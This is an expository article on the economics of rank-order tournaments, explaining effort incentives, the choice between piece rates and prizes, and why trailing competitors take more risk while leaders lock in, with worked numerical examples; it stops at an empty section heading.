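# Rank-Order Tournaments and Risk-Taking by Competitors Who Are Behind

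## How a rank-order tournament works

A rank-order tournament is a contest whose prizes depend only on the order in which competitors finish. In a tennis final, for example, the organizers set the winner's and loser's prize money before the match, and a player who wins by a wide margin earns nothing extra. Promotions, sales bonuses and patent races work the same way, wholly or in part.

The modern theory starts with *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, in which Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why a firm would pay people by rank when it could pay them for what they produce. Their question was about effort, but their model also led economists to ask whether rank pay changes how much risk competitors take, especially those who are behind and have little more to lose. Economists have looked for that effect among fund managers, executives and athletes. Companies racing to build AI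 systems also compete partly for rank. The answers to both questions depend on the chance that a small change in one competitor's result changes the order of finish.

### Two competitors and one prize

Suppose a firm pays a bonus to whichever of two salespeople, Ann and Ben, sells more in a year. Each chooses how hard to work and also has good or bad luck, such as a large customer moving to town or a road closing for repairs. Sales equal effort plus luck. The firm sees only each person's sales, so it cannot tell how much came from effort and how much from luck.

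The luck has a mean, or average over very many repetitions, of zero. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how widely results scatter. The standard deviation, written s, is the square root of the variance and has the same units as sales. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 percent within two. The height of the curve at any point is the density there, and multiplying it by the width of a narrow interval around that point gives the chance that a result falls inside the interval. A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more variable without changing their average, as when a sure 5 is swapped for a coin toss between 0 and 10.

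A risk-neutral person likes the sure 5 and the coin toss equally, while a risk-averse person prefers the sure 5. The pay scheme can also affect the choice. A convex payoff rises faster with good results than it falls with bad ones, so a wider range of outcomes raises average pay. For example, a trader who keeps a tenth of any profit and bears none of the losses has a convex payoff. A coin toss between gaining and losing 100 makes the firm nothing on average, before the trader's pay, but pays the trader an average of 5. Under a rank-order prize, by contrast, Ann's pay stays flat at the loser's prize until her sales reach Ben's, then jumps to the winner's prize and stays flat from there.

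In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each competitor, in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. Each competitor chooses a single level of effort in a pure-strategy equilibrium, while in a mixed-strategy equilibrium competitors pick at random among several levels, with fixed odds.

### How much effort the prize buys

Write e₁ for Ann's effort and e₂ for Ben's, W₁ for the winner's prize and W₂ for the loser's, and C(e) for what effort costs the person who makes it. Ann wins if her effort plus her luck exceeds Ben's effort plus his. Put differently, she wins if Ben's luck minus her own comes to less than e₁ − e₂. Let G(x) be the probability that this luck difference falls below x, and let g(x) be its density at x. Ann's chance of winning is then G(e₁ − e₂), and her expected payoff is

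W₂ + G(e₁ − e₂) × (W₁ − W₂) − C(e₁).

A little more effort raises her chance of winning at the rate g(e₁ − e₂), and every point of probability is worth the prize spread, W₁ − W₂, which is the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. She keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. Ben faces the same problem. Since the two are alike, they choose the same effort in equilibrium, the difference e₁ − e₂ is zero, and Lazear and Rosen arrive at the condition on which nearly everything later in this literature builds:

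C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

Here C′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, the cost of one more small unit. The right-hand side is the prize spread times the probability density of the difference in luck, evaluated at zero.

Extra effort changes Ann's pay only if she would otherwise have narrowly lost. Her incentive therefore depends on the density at zero, which measures how often the two would finish almost level. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) extends this point to contests with many competitors and many prizes, where incentives again come from near ties at each rank that separates one prize from the next.

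The absolute size of the prizes drops out. Raise both by 1,000 and nobody works any harder, though more people may want to enter.

If each competitor's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difference between two independent draws has standard deviation s√2 and a density at zero of 1/(2s√π). Suppose the prize spread is 10, s is 2, and the cost of effort is e²/2, so the marginal cost is e. The density is then 1/(4 × 1.772), or about 0.141, and equilibrium effort is 10 × 0.141, or about 1.41. If s doubles to 4, effort halves to about 0.71, because more luck makes close finishes less likely and a given increase in effort then raises the probability of winning by less.

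Ann and Ben still each win half the time, as they would if neither worked. With a loser's prize of zero, each expects 5 in prize money and spends about 1 on effort. Both would be better off if they could agree not to work, but the agreement would not hold because either could gain by working a little.

Variance is a good guide to effort when luck is normally distributed, but not in general. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows this with two examples in which luck ranges from −1 to 1. In one, the density is a triangle that peaks at zero; in the other, it is a V, lowest at zero and highest at the two ends. The V has three times the variance of the triangle, yet both produce the same effort in a two-person contest, because two draws from either are equally likely to land close together. With four or more competitors and a single prize, the triangle produces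 less effort than the V despite its lower variance. A stricter comparison works for every prize scheme and any number of competitors. One kind of luck lowers effort relative to another if the distance between any two of its percentiles is at least as large as the distance between the same percentiles of the other, and larger for some pairs. Stretching a bell curve meets this condition, which is why doubling s lowers effort in the example.

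### Why the contest needs luck

The formula fails when luck matters too little. As s shrinks, g(0) grows without limit, so the formula implies that a tiny prize should draw out enormous effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, ask why a competitor would then "work at all". If he stops working he will surely lose, but he gives up only half a chance at the prize spread and saves the whole cost of his effort. Once the effort implied by the formula costs more than that half-chance is worth, nobody will supply it.

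The worked example shows where this happens. The table changes only s and keeps the prize spread at 10, the loser's prize at zero and the cost at e²/2.

| Standard deviation of luck (s) | Effort from the formula | Cost of that effort | Expected payoff | Pure-strategy equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 4.75 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.99 | 4.01 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.82 | 3.98 | 1.02 | Yes |
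| 0.9 | 3.13 | 4.91 | 0.09 | Yes, barely |
| 0.5 | 5.64 | 15.92 | −10.92 | No |

At s = 0.5, the formula has each competitor spending almost 16 for an even chance at 10. Each would do better to make no effort and take the loser's prize. But if Ben makes no effort, Ann can win with modest effort, which gives Ben a reason to outdo her, and the cycle continues, so no pair of definite efforts is stable.

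Only a mixed-strategy equilibrium remains. Nalebuff and Stiglitz solve the extreme case with no luck, in which whoever works slightly harder wins for certain. With the numbers above, each competitor chooses effort at random between 0 and about 4.47, from a distribution that makes the expected payoff zero for every choice. Average effort is about 2.98, a little less than the 3.13 that competitors supply at s = 0.9. So the last gain in the ranking's accuracy slightly reduces average effort.

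That result holds beyond one example. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) study a close variant of the Lazear-Rosen contest in which luck multiplies output instead of adding to it. They find that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists only when luck is above a threshold, and that total output peaks exactly at the threshold if the marginal cost of effort rises with effort. Below the threshold, competitors randomize between low and high effort, which is wasteful because a steady middle effort would produce the same average output at a lower cost.

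Adding competitors can cause the same problem as removing luck. With one prize among a hundred contestants, a person who stops trying gives up a one-in-a-hundred chance and saves all the effort. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) gives general conditions under which a stable symmetric level of effort exists. Luck must vary enough, and the cost of effort must be high enough and rise steeply enough, but the shape of the distribution of luck hardly matters for existence. Most papers assume that such conditions hold, as Lazear and Rosen did.

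### Rank pay and piece rates

The natural alternative to a prize is a piece rate, which pays workers in proportion to their own output, regardless of what others produce. If each unit of output sells for V and firms compete for workers until profits fall to zero, the piece rate equals V. A risk-neutral worker then raises effort until its marginal cost equals V. This amount of effort is efficient because the cost of any more would exceed the value of the output it adds.

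Lazear and Rosen proved that a tournament can do exactly as well. If the firm sets the prize spread at V/g(0), the effort condition again makes marginal cost equal V. Competition pushes firms toward this spread. A firm that offers a wider one gets more effort from its workers, but the extra effort is a burden on them, and a rival can lure them away with a smaller spread.

Suppose a unit of output sells for 1, with s = 2 and a cost of e²/2 as before. Efficient effort is then 1, which takes a spread of about 7.09. Average pay must equal average output, which is 1, so the winner gets about 4.54 and the loser gets about −2.54, meaning the loser pays the firm. Lazear and Rosen read this as an entrance fee. Each worker puts up 3.54, the winner takes both stakes, and each also receives the average value of the output. If luck grows, the firm has to raise the stakes in proportion to s to keep effort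 at 1. In the earlier example, the spread stayed at 10, so extra luck reduced effort.

The equality needs risk-neutral workers of equal ability, enough luck for the equilibrium to exist and an employer who knows how to set the spread. Under these conditions, the choice between the two schemes depends on whether output or rank costs less to measure. Sales are easy to count, so salespeople often work for piece rates. A vice-president's contribution to a company is hard to measure, but colleagues may still agree on which of two vice-presidents is better. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, though his skills cannot have tripled overnight. In their account, the president's salary is a prize meant to make all the vice-presidents work for it.

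Piece rates and prizes are no longer equally good when workers are risk-averse. In their working paper, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) computed two numerical examples and concluded that piece rates suit jobs with little luck and prizes suit jobs with a lot of it. The published article reports nearly the reverse. For workers whose dislike of a given gamble does not change with wealth, piece rates are better at every level of luck, at least when luck is normally distributed and costs are quadratic. For workers who mind a gamble less as they grow richer, prizes are better only when luck plays a small role. Lazear and Rosen say they could not characterize the general conditions.

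Lazear and Rosen had compared tournaments with two simple alternatives, a straight-line piece rate and a fixed standard that a worker either meets or misses. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, allowed the employer any individual contract, meaning any rule that links a worker's pay to that worker's own output. They showed that if competitors' luck is independent, the best individual contract always beats the best tournament, for any number of workers. Their proof starts with any tournament and works out, for each level of output, how satisfied a worker who produced that much would be on average, given the uncertainty about his rank. It then replaces the uncertain prize with a sure amount that leaves him equally satisfied. He has the same reason to work as before but no longer bears the risk of his rivals' luck, and because he dislikes risk, the sure amount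 costs the employer less.

### When everyone has the same bad year

Paying by rank is easier to justify when some of the luck affects all competitors. A recession hurts every salesperson in the region, and a hard exam lowers every student's score. Green and Stokey describe a tournament as judging each worker against a random standard, the rival's output. That standard is useful when the rival's output varies mostly for reasons that also affect the worker's own, because it then rises and falls with shared conditions. Variation specific to the rival only adds noise.

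The variances in Lazear and Rosen give a rough version of the trade-off. Suppose each worker's private luck has variance 4 and a shock common to both workers has variance 25. A worker on a piece rate is exposed to both, for a total variance of 29. Comparing the two workers cancels the common shock but adds their private luck together, for a variance of 8. Without the common shock, the variances would be 4 and 8, and rank would be the noisier measure. The two methods are equally noisy when the common shock has the same variance as one worker's private luck.

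Green and Stokey prove two theorems about this for risk-averse workers and a risk-neutral employer. If the common shock varies enough, the best tournament beats the best set of individual contracts, even with only two workers. For any given common shock, an employer who runs a tournament with enough competitors does almost as well as if he observed the shock directly, because he can infer almost exactly from a worker's rank in a large group how much that worker produced apart from the shock. The best tournament in their model is also the same whatever the size of the common shock, so an employer can set the prizes without knowing how volatile the market will be.

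In Green and Stokey's model, the shock raises or lowers output without changing the return to effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz let the shock change that return. An hour of selling brings in more in a good year than in a bad one, and workers know which kind of year it is before they decide how hard to work. The efficient response is to work more when work pays better. A contest encourages this without renegotiation, because effort affects rankings more in a good year. A piece rate does so less well when workers are risk-averse, and in some cases they even work less when conditions improve. Nalebuff and Stiglitz call this advantage of contests flexibility, and compare it to grading on a curve, which lets a teacher use one grading rule for exams of unknown difficulty. They consider it the main attraction of competitive pay, but concede that firms seem to use such pay less than its advantages would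 suggest. They suggest the reason may be aspects of workers' satisfaction that economic models usually leave out, such as the work environment. Another drawback they identify is that a contest gives workers no motive to cooperate with rivals and can reward sabotage.

### Unequal competitors

Suppose Ann and Ben are no longer equally good, and Ann would outsell Ben by 4 if both worked equally hard. The prize spread is still 10 and s is still 2. A near tie now requires Ben's luck to beat Ann's by about 4, which is less common than a difference near zero. The relevant density is therefore g(4), which is lower than g(0) by a factor of about 2.7, and each competitor's effort falls from 1.41 to about 0.52. Ann can relax because she wins about 92 percent of the time, and Ben sees little point in trying for the same reason.

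More luck can raise effort in an unequal contest like this one. Between equals, cutting s from 2 to 1 doubles effort. With the gap of 4, the same cut lowers effort from 0.52 to 0.05, because the better seller now wins almost every time. Effort at that gap is highest when s is about 2.8. Morgan and colleagues find the same forces in their own model, where a more accurate ranking discourages weak contestants and makes strong ones complacent if they are unequal enough.

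The direct remedy is a handicap. Crediting Ben with 4 extra units makes the contest level again and returns effort to 1.41. Without the handicap, the firm would need a prize spread of about 27 to get the same effort. Nalebuff and Stiglitz recommend golf-style handicaps wherever differences in ability are known, arguing that when one competitor is sure to lose, nobody has an incentive to work hard. Lazear and Rosen add that when workers can choose their opponents, the handicap that makes both types willing to compete against each other is only about half of the gap between them, if the gap is small. The stronger player keeps an edge because his higher output adds more money to the prize fund.

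All this assumes that everyone knows which workers are better. Lazear and Rosen show that if only the workers know this, they will not sort themselves into leagues. Weaker workers prefer the contest meant for stronger ones, where the prizes are better, and their presence distorts effort for everyone. Firms therefore use credentials and past results to decide who may compete. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic contests*, call such entry "climbing" but treat it as a problem that a contest's designer can manage.

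### What competitors cannot choose

Competitors in the Lazear-Rosen model choose their effort once, before any results come in, and learn where they stand only when the contest is over, so no one holds a lead partway through. If someone did, a lead of 4 units won in the first half would enter the formula in the same way as Ann's 4 units of extra ability.

Competitors in the basic model also cannot change s, so a salesperson who has fallen behind cannot drop ten small accounts to chase one enormous one. Lazear and Rosen state this restriction in a footnote to the published article and add that it makes no difference if workers are risk-neutral. In the working paper, they worry that risk-averse workers might give up some output to make it steadier, but they leave the problem "for some other occasion". Nalebuff and Stiglitz expected contests instead to push workers toward riskier and more profitable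 techniques, which they thought welcome in research and development. They also noted that a simple prize scheme has too few adjustable terms to control both how hard people work and which techniques they pick. Later theorists have taken up the problem. In *Choosing your own luck*, for example, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let competitors choose the distribution of their luck along with their effort.

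## Why a competitor who is behind gains from risk

Suppose effort is fixed and competitors choose only how variable their results will be. Ann and Ben are halfway through their year-long contest for the bonus, and Ann has sold 10 units more than Ben. For the rest of the year, each can stick to regular accounts or pursue a few very large customers. Both plans bring in the same sales on average, but pursuing large customers makes the total much less predictable.

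Write L for Ann's lead, s₁ for the standard deviation of her remaining sales and s₂ for that of Ben's. If the two results are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(s₁² + s₂²), and Ben wins with probability

Φ(−L / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. More variance from either competitor moves the fraction closer to zero and Ben's chance closer to one half. Ben therefore wants more variance from both of them, and Ann wants less. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, credit this observation to an unpublished 1987 paper by Bronars.

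If both stick to regular accounts, with standard deviations of 5, Ben overtakes Ann 7.9 percent of the time. If he alone turns to large customers and s₂ rises to 20, he wins 31.4 percent of the time. His bad outcomes also get worse, so he may finish 40 units behind instead of 10, but the loser's prize is the same. For someone in Ben's position, rank pay therefore works much like a convex payoff. The opposite is true for Ann, who will probably win anyway, so a good surprise adds little and a bad one may make her lose the prize.

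### What a gamble can cost and still be worth taking

So far the gamble has been free, since both plans have the same average. Ben would also take one that lowers his average sales. Let S be the standard deviation of the difference between the two results before he switches plans, and S′ the standard deviation afterwards. Switching raises his chance of winning as long as it costs him, on average, less than

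L × (S′/S − 1).

In the example, S is 7.07 and S′ is 20.62, so the limit is about 19 units. With a plan that loses 10 units on average, Ben expects to finish 20 behind, but his chance of winning more than doubles, from 7.9 to 16.6 percent.

The most Ben would give up in average sales for the same increase in risk grows in proportion to the gap. It is about 2 units when he is one unit behind and 38 units when he is 20 units behind.

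A leader will likewise give up average sales to reduce risk. Suppose Ann's accounts are the volatile ones, with a standard deviation of 20, and Ben's standard deviation is 5. She wins 68.6 percent of the time. Moving to accounts with a standard deviation of 5 would raise that to 92.1 percent, and she would accept a loss of up to 6.6 units of average sales to do it. The firm gains nothing when either of them gives up sales this way. One of them will collect the bonus regardless, so the lost sales only change each one's chance of winning it.

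A trailing competitor needs a chance of a large gain, and not every risk provides one. Suppose Ann's final total is certain and Ben, 10 units behind, can take a bet that gains 5 units nine times in ten and loses 45 the tenth time. The bet is a mean-preserving spread with a standard deviation of 15, but it can never win him the bonus. The reverse bet, which loses 5 units nine times in ten and gains 45 the tenth time, has the same mean and standard deviation and gives him a 10 percent chance of winning. The general result therefore requires restricting the shape of the risk, and Chen and colleagues assume symmetric distributions with a single peak.

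They also need a limit on how much risk anyone can take. Otherwise, Ben could push his chance of winning as close to one half as he liked, and Ann's choice would stop mattering. With the limit, the two-person contest has a single equilibrium, in which the trailing competitor takes as much risk as possible and the leader takes none, however small the lead. Chen and colleagues call the leader's choice locking in. Their proof compares the two ways Ann's luck could change the result. A good draw can win her the contest after Ben has had a very good half-year and passed her, while a bad draw can lose her a contest she would have won. Because Ben's average is below hers, he is more likely to end up a given distance below her than the same distance above her, so her luck is more likely to turn a win into a loss than a loss into a win.

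### When the leader can copy the gamble

The formula applies only when the two results are independent. If they are correlated, the variance of the difference becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂, where ρ is the correlation, from −1 when the results move in exactly opposite directions to 1 when they move exactly together. Suppose Ben has raised his standard deviation to 20 and is still 10 units behind. Ann can respond in several ways.

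| Ann's response | Ben's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Takes no risk | 30.9% |
| Takes equal but independent risk | 36.2% |
| Takes equal risk, with a correlation of 0.5 | 30.9% |
| Takes equal risk, with a correlation of 0.9 | 13.2% |
| Copies Ben's bet exactly | 0% |

If Ann chases the same large customers as Ben and wins or loses them along with him, her lead never changes. Taking as much risk as Ben is safer for her than taking none if the correlation between their results exceeds one half. Ben has to find a bet that she does not share, ideally one that pays off when hers fails. If each result has a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation is −1, he would win 40.1 percent of the time.

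In a race between two sailboats, the leader can use a tactic called covering, in which it stays close to the boat behind and turns when it turns, so that both meet the same wind. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, uses this comparison in a model of two firms with fixed research budgets. In each period, each firm picks one of two research paths, and success moves it one step up a ladder of product quality. The firms succeed or fail together if they pick the same path, as two laboratories testing the same ceramic for a superconductor might, and independently if they pick different ones.

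A firm far enough ahead already earns the highest profit available, so it would gain less from another step ahead than it would lose from a step back. It wants to preserve the gap, and the best way to do that is to take the same path as its rival. The firm behind wants to change the gap, so it tries to take the other path. When the paths are equally promising, the firms are playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A predictable choice would help the rival, so each firm picks its path at random.

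When one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. Suppose the better path succeeds 52 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. In a period when the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard gains a step with probability 0.24 and loses one with probability 0.26. The laggard accepts worse odds because following the leader would leave it just as far behind. The gap therefore widens on average, although the firms spend the same amount and their combined profit never changes. Cabral proves this only for paths that are nearly equally likely to succeed, and in the main version only for large leads. If one path is much better, both firms take it.

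Copying can also produce a leader who takes more risk than the trailing competitor. Suppose Ann and Ben manage investment funds, Ann is 10 points ahead, and each must hold either cash, which earns nothing, or the same risky asset, which returns 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 20. If both make the same choice, Ann wins. Ben wins if he alone holds the asset and it gains more than 10 points (a 40.1 percent chance), or if Ann alone holds it and it loses more than 10 (a 22.7 percent chance). In equilibrium, Ann holds the asset 64 percent of the time and Ben only 36 percent, and he wins about one contest in seven. Because the asset's average return is positive, Ben is more likely to win when he alone holds it than when Ann alone does, so Ann has more reason to guard against the first case by holding it herself.

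Chen and colleagues report that Taylor (2003) found this reversed pattern in a model of two funds, each choosing between a risky and a riskless option. Basak and Makarov reach a similar conclusion for funds that cannot sell short (bet on a price fall by selling borrowed shares). In their model, managers who are ahead partway through the year hold more volatile portfolios than those who are behind. A leader with a volatile portfolio may therefore be responding to rank-based pay just as much as a leader who cuts risk to protect the lead. To interpret a leader's choice, an observer needs to know how closely the leader's bets match those of the competitors behind. Nieken and Sliwka, in *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, allow any degree of correlation between two contestants' risky options. They find that the choice of risk depends crucially on this correlation, as well as on the size of the lead, and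 their laboratory subjects mostly behaved as predicted.

### Three or more competitors

A leader with several rivals has to beat the best of them, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a very good half-year. Chen and colleagues show that this affects how much risk the leader takes. In their model, everyone has equal ability, competitors can take risk up to a limit without penalty, and only first place earns a prize. In the last stage, every trailing competitor still takes as much risk as possible. The leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough, and otherwise takes as much risk as everyone else.

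The table gives the leader's chance of winning when all the rivals are level with one another and each has a standard deviation of 20. The leader takes either no risk or the same amount as each rival, independently of them.

| Number of rivals | Lead | Leader locks in | Leader takes equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 17.8% | 32.3% |
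| 10 | 30 | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 60 | 98.7% | 89.6% |

A leader with only one rival does better by locking in a lead of any size. With more rivals, locking in is better only if the lead is large enough, above about 10.5 with two rivals and about 29 with ten. A leader who locks in a lead of 10 against ten rivals has only a 2.5 percent chance of winning, because each rival has a 69.1 percent chance of falling short and all ten must do so (0.691 to the tenth power is about 0.025). Each rival is then about four times as likely to win as the leader.

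Chen and colleagues locate this switching point from the distribution of the best rival's result. That distribution has a long upper tail, so its mode, the most likely value, is below its median, the value that the result exceeds half the time. With ten rivals, the mode is about 28 units above their common starting point and the median is about 30. A leader below the mode should take as much risk as possible, because the best rival is more likely to finish a little above the leader's position than a little below it. A leader above the median wins more than half the time by taking no risk, and larger and larger gambles would lower that chance toward one half. The switching point lies between the mode and the median, and its exact position depends on how much risk the rules or the market allow.

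Locking in helps most at intermediate leads. With ten rivals, it adds nearly 14 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning at a lead of 40, but only about 9 at a lead of 60, because a leader that far ahead will probably win either way.

The same reasoning applies before anyone is ahead. Suppose three competitors start level, two of them gamble, and the third takes no risk. The third wins only if both gambles turn out badly, which happens a quarter of the time, instead of the third of the time expected in an even contest. Against ten gamblers, a cautious competitor would win about once in a thousand contests instead of once in eleven. Everyone therefore begins by taking as much risk as possible, and Chen and colleagues add that a competitor who gains an early lead can lock it in later. But in a two-person contest between equals, any amount of early risk is an equilibrium, since each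 has an even chance of being ahead at the halfway point.

In the usual two-person account, the trailing competitor raises risk partway through the contest to catch up. In this model, which has several competitors, the trailing ones were already taking as much risk as they could, and only the leader has a reason to change. Both accounts predict that leaders will take less risk than those behind them, so comparing the two groups cannot show which account is right. The size of the lead can help, because a leader with many rivals should cut risk only when well ahead, and Chen and colleagues report that leading mutual funds do this. The test is not conclusive, however. Chen and colleagues note that Goriaev, Palomino and Prat (2003) had already found that the size of the lead matters with only two funds if changing the level of risk is costly.

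Copying is also harder with many rivals, because a leader can match one rival's bet but not ten different ones. Cabral suspects that research races are like sailing races, where the leading boat's best tactics become much more complicated once there are more than two boats. Competitors who are behind still benefit from betting differently from the others. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* recommends that, when fewer than half of the contestants can win, a contestant should increase variability and reduce correlation with the others. In an extension of their model, Chen and colleagues likewise find that trailing funds gain nothing from risks that other funds share, such as a bet on the whole market, because the leader could cancel the effect by making the same bet.

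### Contests that run in stages

A competitor who can change plans along the way also has to decide when to gamble. If gambling doesn't lower the competitor's average result, it is best to start at once. Suppose luck builds up evenly over the rest of the year and Ben waits until halfway through that period to raise his standard deviation from 5 to 20. His chance of winning is then about 26 percent, compared with 31.4 percent if he starts immediately, because he has only half as much time for a lucky run.

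When a gamble lowers average sales, the same gap can justify gambling to the end if little time remains but not if more remains. Suppose chasing large customers lowers Ben's average sales by 5 units a month. Gambling is still better than never gambling only if it lowers his expected total by less than about 19 units. That limit depends on the gap and on the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the ratio is the same for three months as for five. With three months left, gambling to the end lowers his expected total by 15 units, so it is better than never gambling. With five months left, it lowers the total by 25 units, so it is worse.

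McNamara (1988), in *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices*, studied an early version of the continuous problem. Two players control how variable the gap between them is, but not its average movement, and each tries to be ahead at a fixed final time. When the average movement is zero, the best strategies follow from the two-person formula: at every moment, the player who is behind takes the greatest risk and the leader takes the least.

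Many races have no fixed end. Firms competing on product quality, for example, earn money throughout, and the one with the better product earns more. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, study two players who affect only the variance of the gap between them and receive a continuous payoff that rises with their position but never above a ceiling. They find a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's choice depends only on the current gap and is the best choice at every gap. In this equilibrium, patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The ceiling helps explain the leader's caution, since a player near it can lose much more than it can gain. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions for the same pattern in an infinite race where firms choose between a safe and a risky technology.

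When the players are close together, the leader may take risks too. Cabral and Anderson give a condition under which both players choose the risky option as long as neither is too far ahead. The gap then changes quickly, and one player soon becomes dominant. In such a race, heavy risk-taking by both players is a sign that the contest is close, but it doesn't show which of them is behind.

*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that contestants should maximize variability when they are in a weak position because of low ability, a large handicap or poor earlier results, and minimize it when they are in a strong one. In some of its contests, a contestant who is neither very weak nor very strong does best with an intermediate level of variability.

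### When the trailing competitor quits

Unlike the models discussed so far, *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) allows competitors to drop out. The title refers to the long, desperate throw that a losing American football team makes in the last seconds of a game. Two competitors race for a prize, and each pays a running cost to stay in. At every moment, each chooses between steady progress and a risky move, whose results vary and may be better or worse on average. The race ends at a random time, and whoever is ahead then takes the whole prize. A competitor who drops out cannot return.

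The competitor behind then never makes steady progress. If he did, the leader could do the same, keep the gap fixed and be sure to win, and the trailing competitor would pay the running cost for nothing. He must therefore gamble or quit. Liu shows that he gambles up to a certain gap, however low the risky move's average return, and quits beyond it. The leader never uses the risky move if it is no better on average than steady progress.

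Liu's equations determine the size of that gap, measured here in years of steady work. In one example, the prize is worth 100, staying in the race costs 5 a year, the race has about a 20 percent chance of ending in any year, and both competitors discount the future at 5 percent. The risky move makes the same average progress as steady work, with a standard deviation of one year's progress after one year. The trailing competitor gambles until he is about 2.0 years behind, then quits. If staying in costs half as much, he quits when he is about 3.0 years behind.

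If the risky move brings no progress on average, the competitor who is behind expects to fall another year behind for every year he gambles. He still gambles until the gap reaches about 1.3 years, because the alternatives are a certain loss and an immediate exit. A worse gamble therefore makes him leave sooner but does not make him play safe. If the gamble becomes bad enough, or loses all its variability, he quits as soon as he falls behind. In many older models of patent races, even a slight lead likewise drives the rival out.

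When a race is likely to end sooner, the trailing competitor expects to incur the running cost for less time before the prize is awarded, which encourages him to stay, but he also has less time to catch up. Liu finds that as the expected length of the race falls, the gap the trailing competitor will tolerate first grows and then shrinks.

The leader may gamble too, for a different reason. Suppose the risky move is somewhat better on average than steady work, but not by enough to justify the risk when the lead is small. When the trailing competitor is close to quitting, a little more progress by the leader would drive him out and make the prize certain, while a setback would do limited harm because the lead is already large. Liu calls this a preemptive motive. In the example, if the risky move averages 10 percent more progress than steady work, the leader starts using it once the trailing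 competitor is within about 0.85 years of his quitting point. If the risky move is better still, both competitors use it whatever the gap between them.

These results differ from Cabral and Anderson's, in which a player far enough ahead always plays safe. In their model, players cannot quit and risk never changes average progress. Liu changes both assumptions, and the leader gambles late only if the rival can be driven out and the risky move is better on average than steady work. Liu shows that each equilibrium is unique within a broad, well-behaved class, but leaves open whether others exist outside it.

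## When competitors choose both effort and risk

Salespeople choose both which customers to pursue and how hard to work, and the first choice affects the second. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, models a Lazear-Rosen contest in which competitors choose both risk and effort. He finds that even equally matched rivals take too much risk and put in little effort.

### Why equal rivals gamble

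Suppose Ann and Ben are level again, with a prize spread of 10, a loser's prize of zero and an effort cost of e²/2. At the start of the year, each picks either steady accounts, with a standard deviation of 2, or large customers, with a standard deviation of 4. Average sales are the same either way. Each then sees the other's choice and decides how hard to work.

Solving such a game begins with the last decision. More total variance makes a near tie less likely, so the effort condition implies that both competitors work less.

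| Who pursues large customers | Effort of each | Cost of that effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.41 | 0.99 | 4.01 |
| One of them | 0.89 | 0.40 | 4.60 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Ann wins half the time in every row, because she and Ben work equally hard and neither has a lead. For her, the rows differ only in how hard she works. She works less with large customers whatever Ben picks, so she is better off choosing them. The same is true for Ben, so both gamble on large customers.

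In the basic contest, Ann and Ben could not keep to an agreement to work less. Here they don't need one, because once both have taken on volatile accounts, neither wants to work hard, and each can see that the other doesn't either. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, calls this "implicit collusion". The firm pays the same prizes but gets half the effort and less predictable sales. It could return effort to 1.41 by doubling the prize spread, but if nothing limits the risk that Ann and Ben can take, they can offset any increase in the spread by taking more risk.

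The collusion works only if each competitor can see the other's choice of risk before deciding how hard to work. Suppose Ben has large customers, expects Ann to have them too, and sets his effort at 0.71. If Ann secretly switches to steady accounts and raises her effort to 0.89, Ben does not respond, and her expected payoff rises slightly, from 4.75 to 4.77.

### A prize for moderate results

Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the competitor with the "most moderate" output instead of the highest. He shows that low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium.

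A simple rule of this kind would pay the bonus to whoever comes closest to a sales target. Suppose Ann and Ben each expect to fall 3 units short of it. If Ben's sales are certain and Ann's have a standard deviation of 4, she wins only when luck adds between 0 and 6 units to her sales, which happens 43 percent of the time. If luck lowers her sales, she ends up further below the target than Ben, and if it adds more than 6 units, she overshoots the target by more than he falls short. Gambling so lowers her chance of winning, and she avoids it if that loss outweighs the benefit of working less. Both still have a reason to work, because more sales bring them closer to the target.

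The firm has to set the target carefully. If the target were far out of reach, whoever sold the most would win again. If it equaled what Ann and Ben already expected to sell, extra work would be as likely to push their sales past it as to bring them closer to it.

Hvide applies both results to the workplace. The first may help explain why companies make so little use of relative performance in executive pay, even though comparing executives would filter out shocks that affect them all. The second may help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

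### When one competitor is ahead

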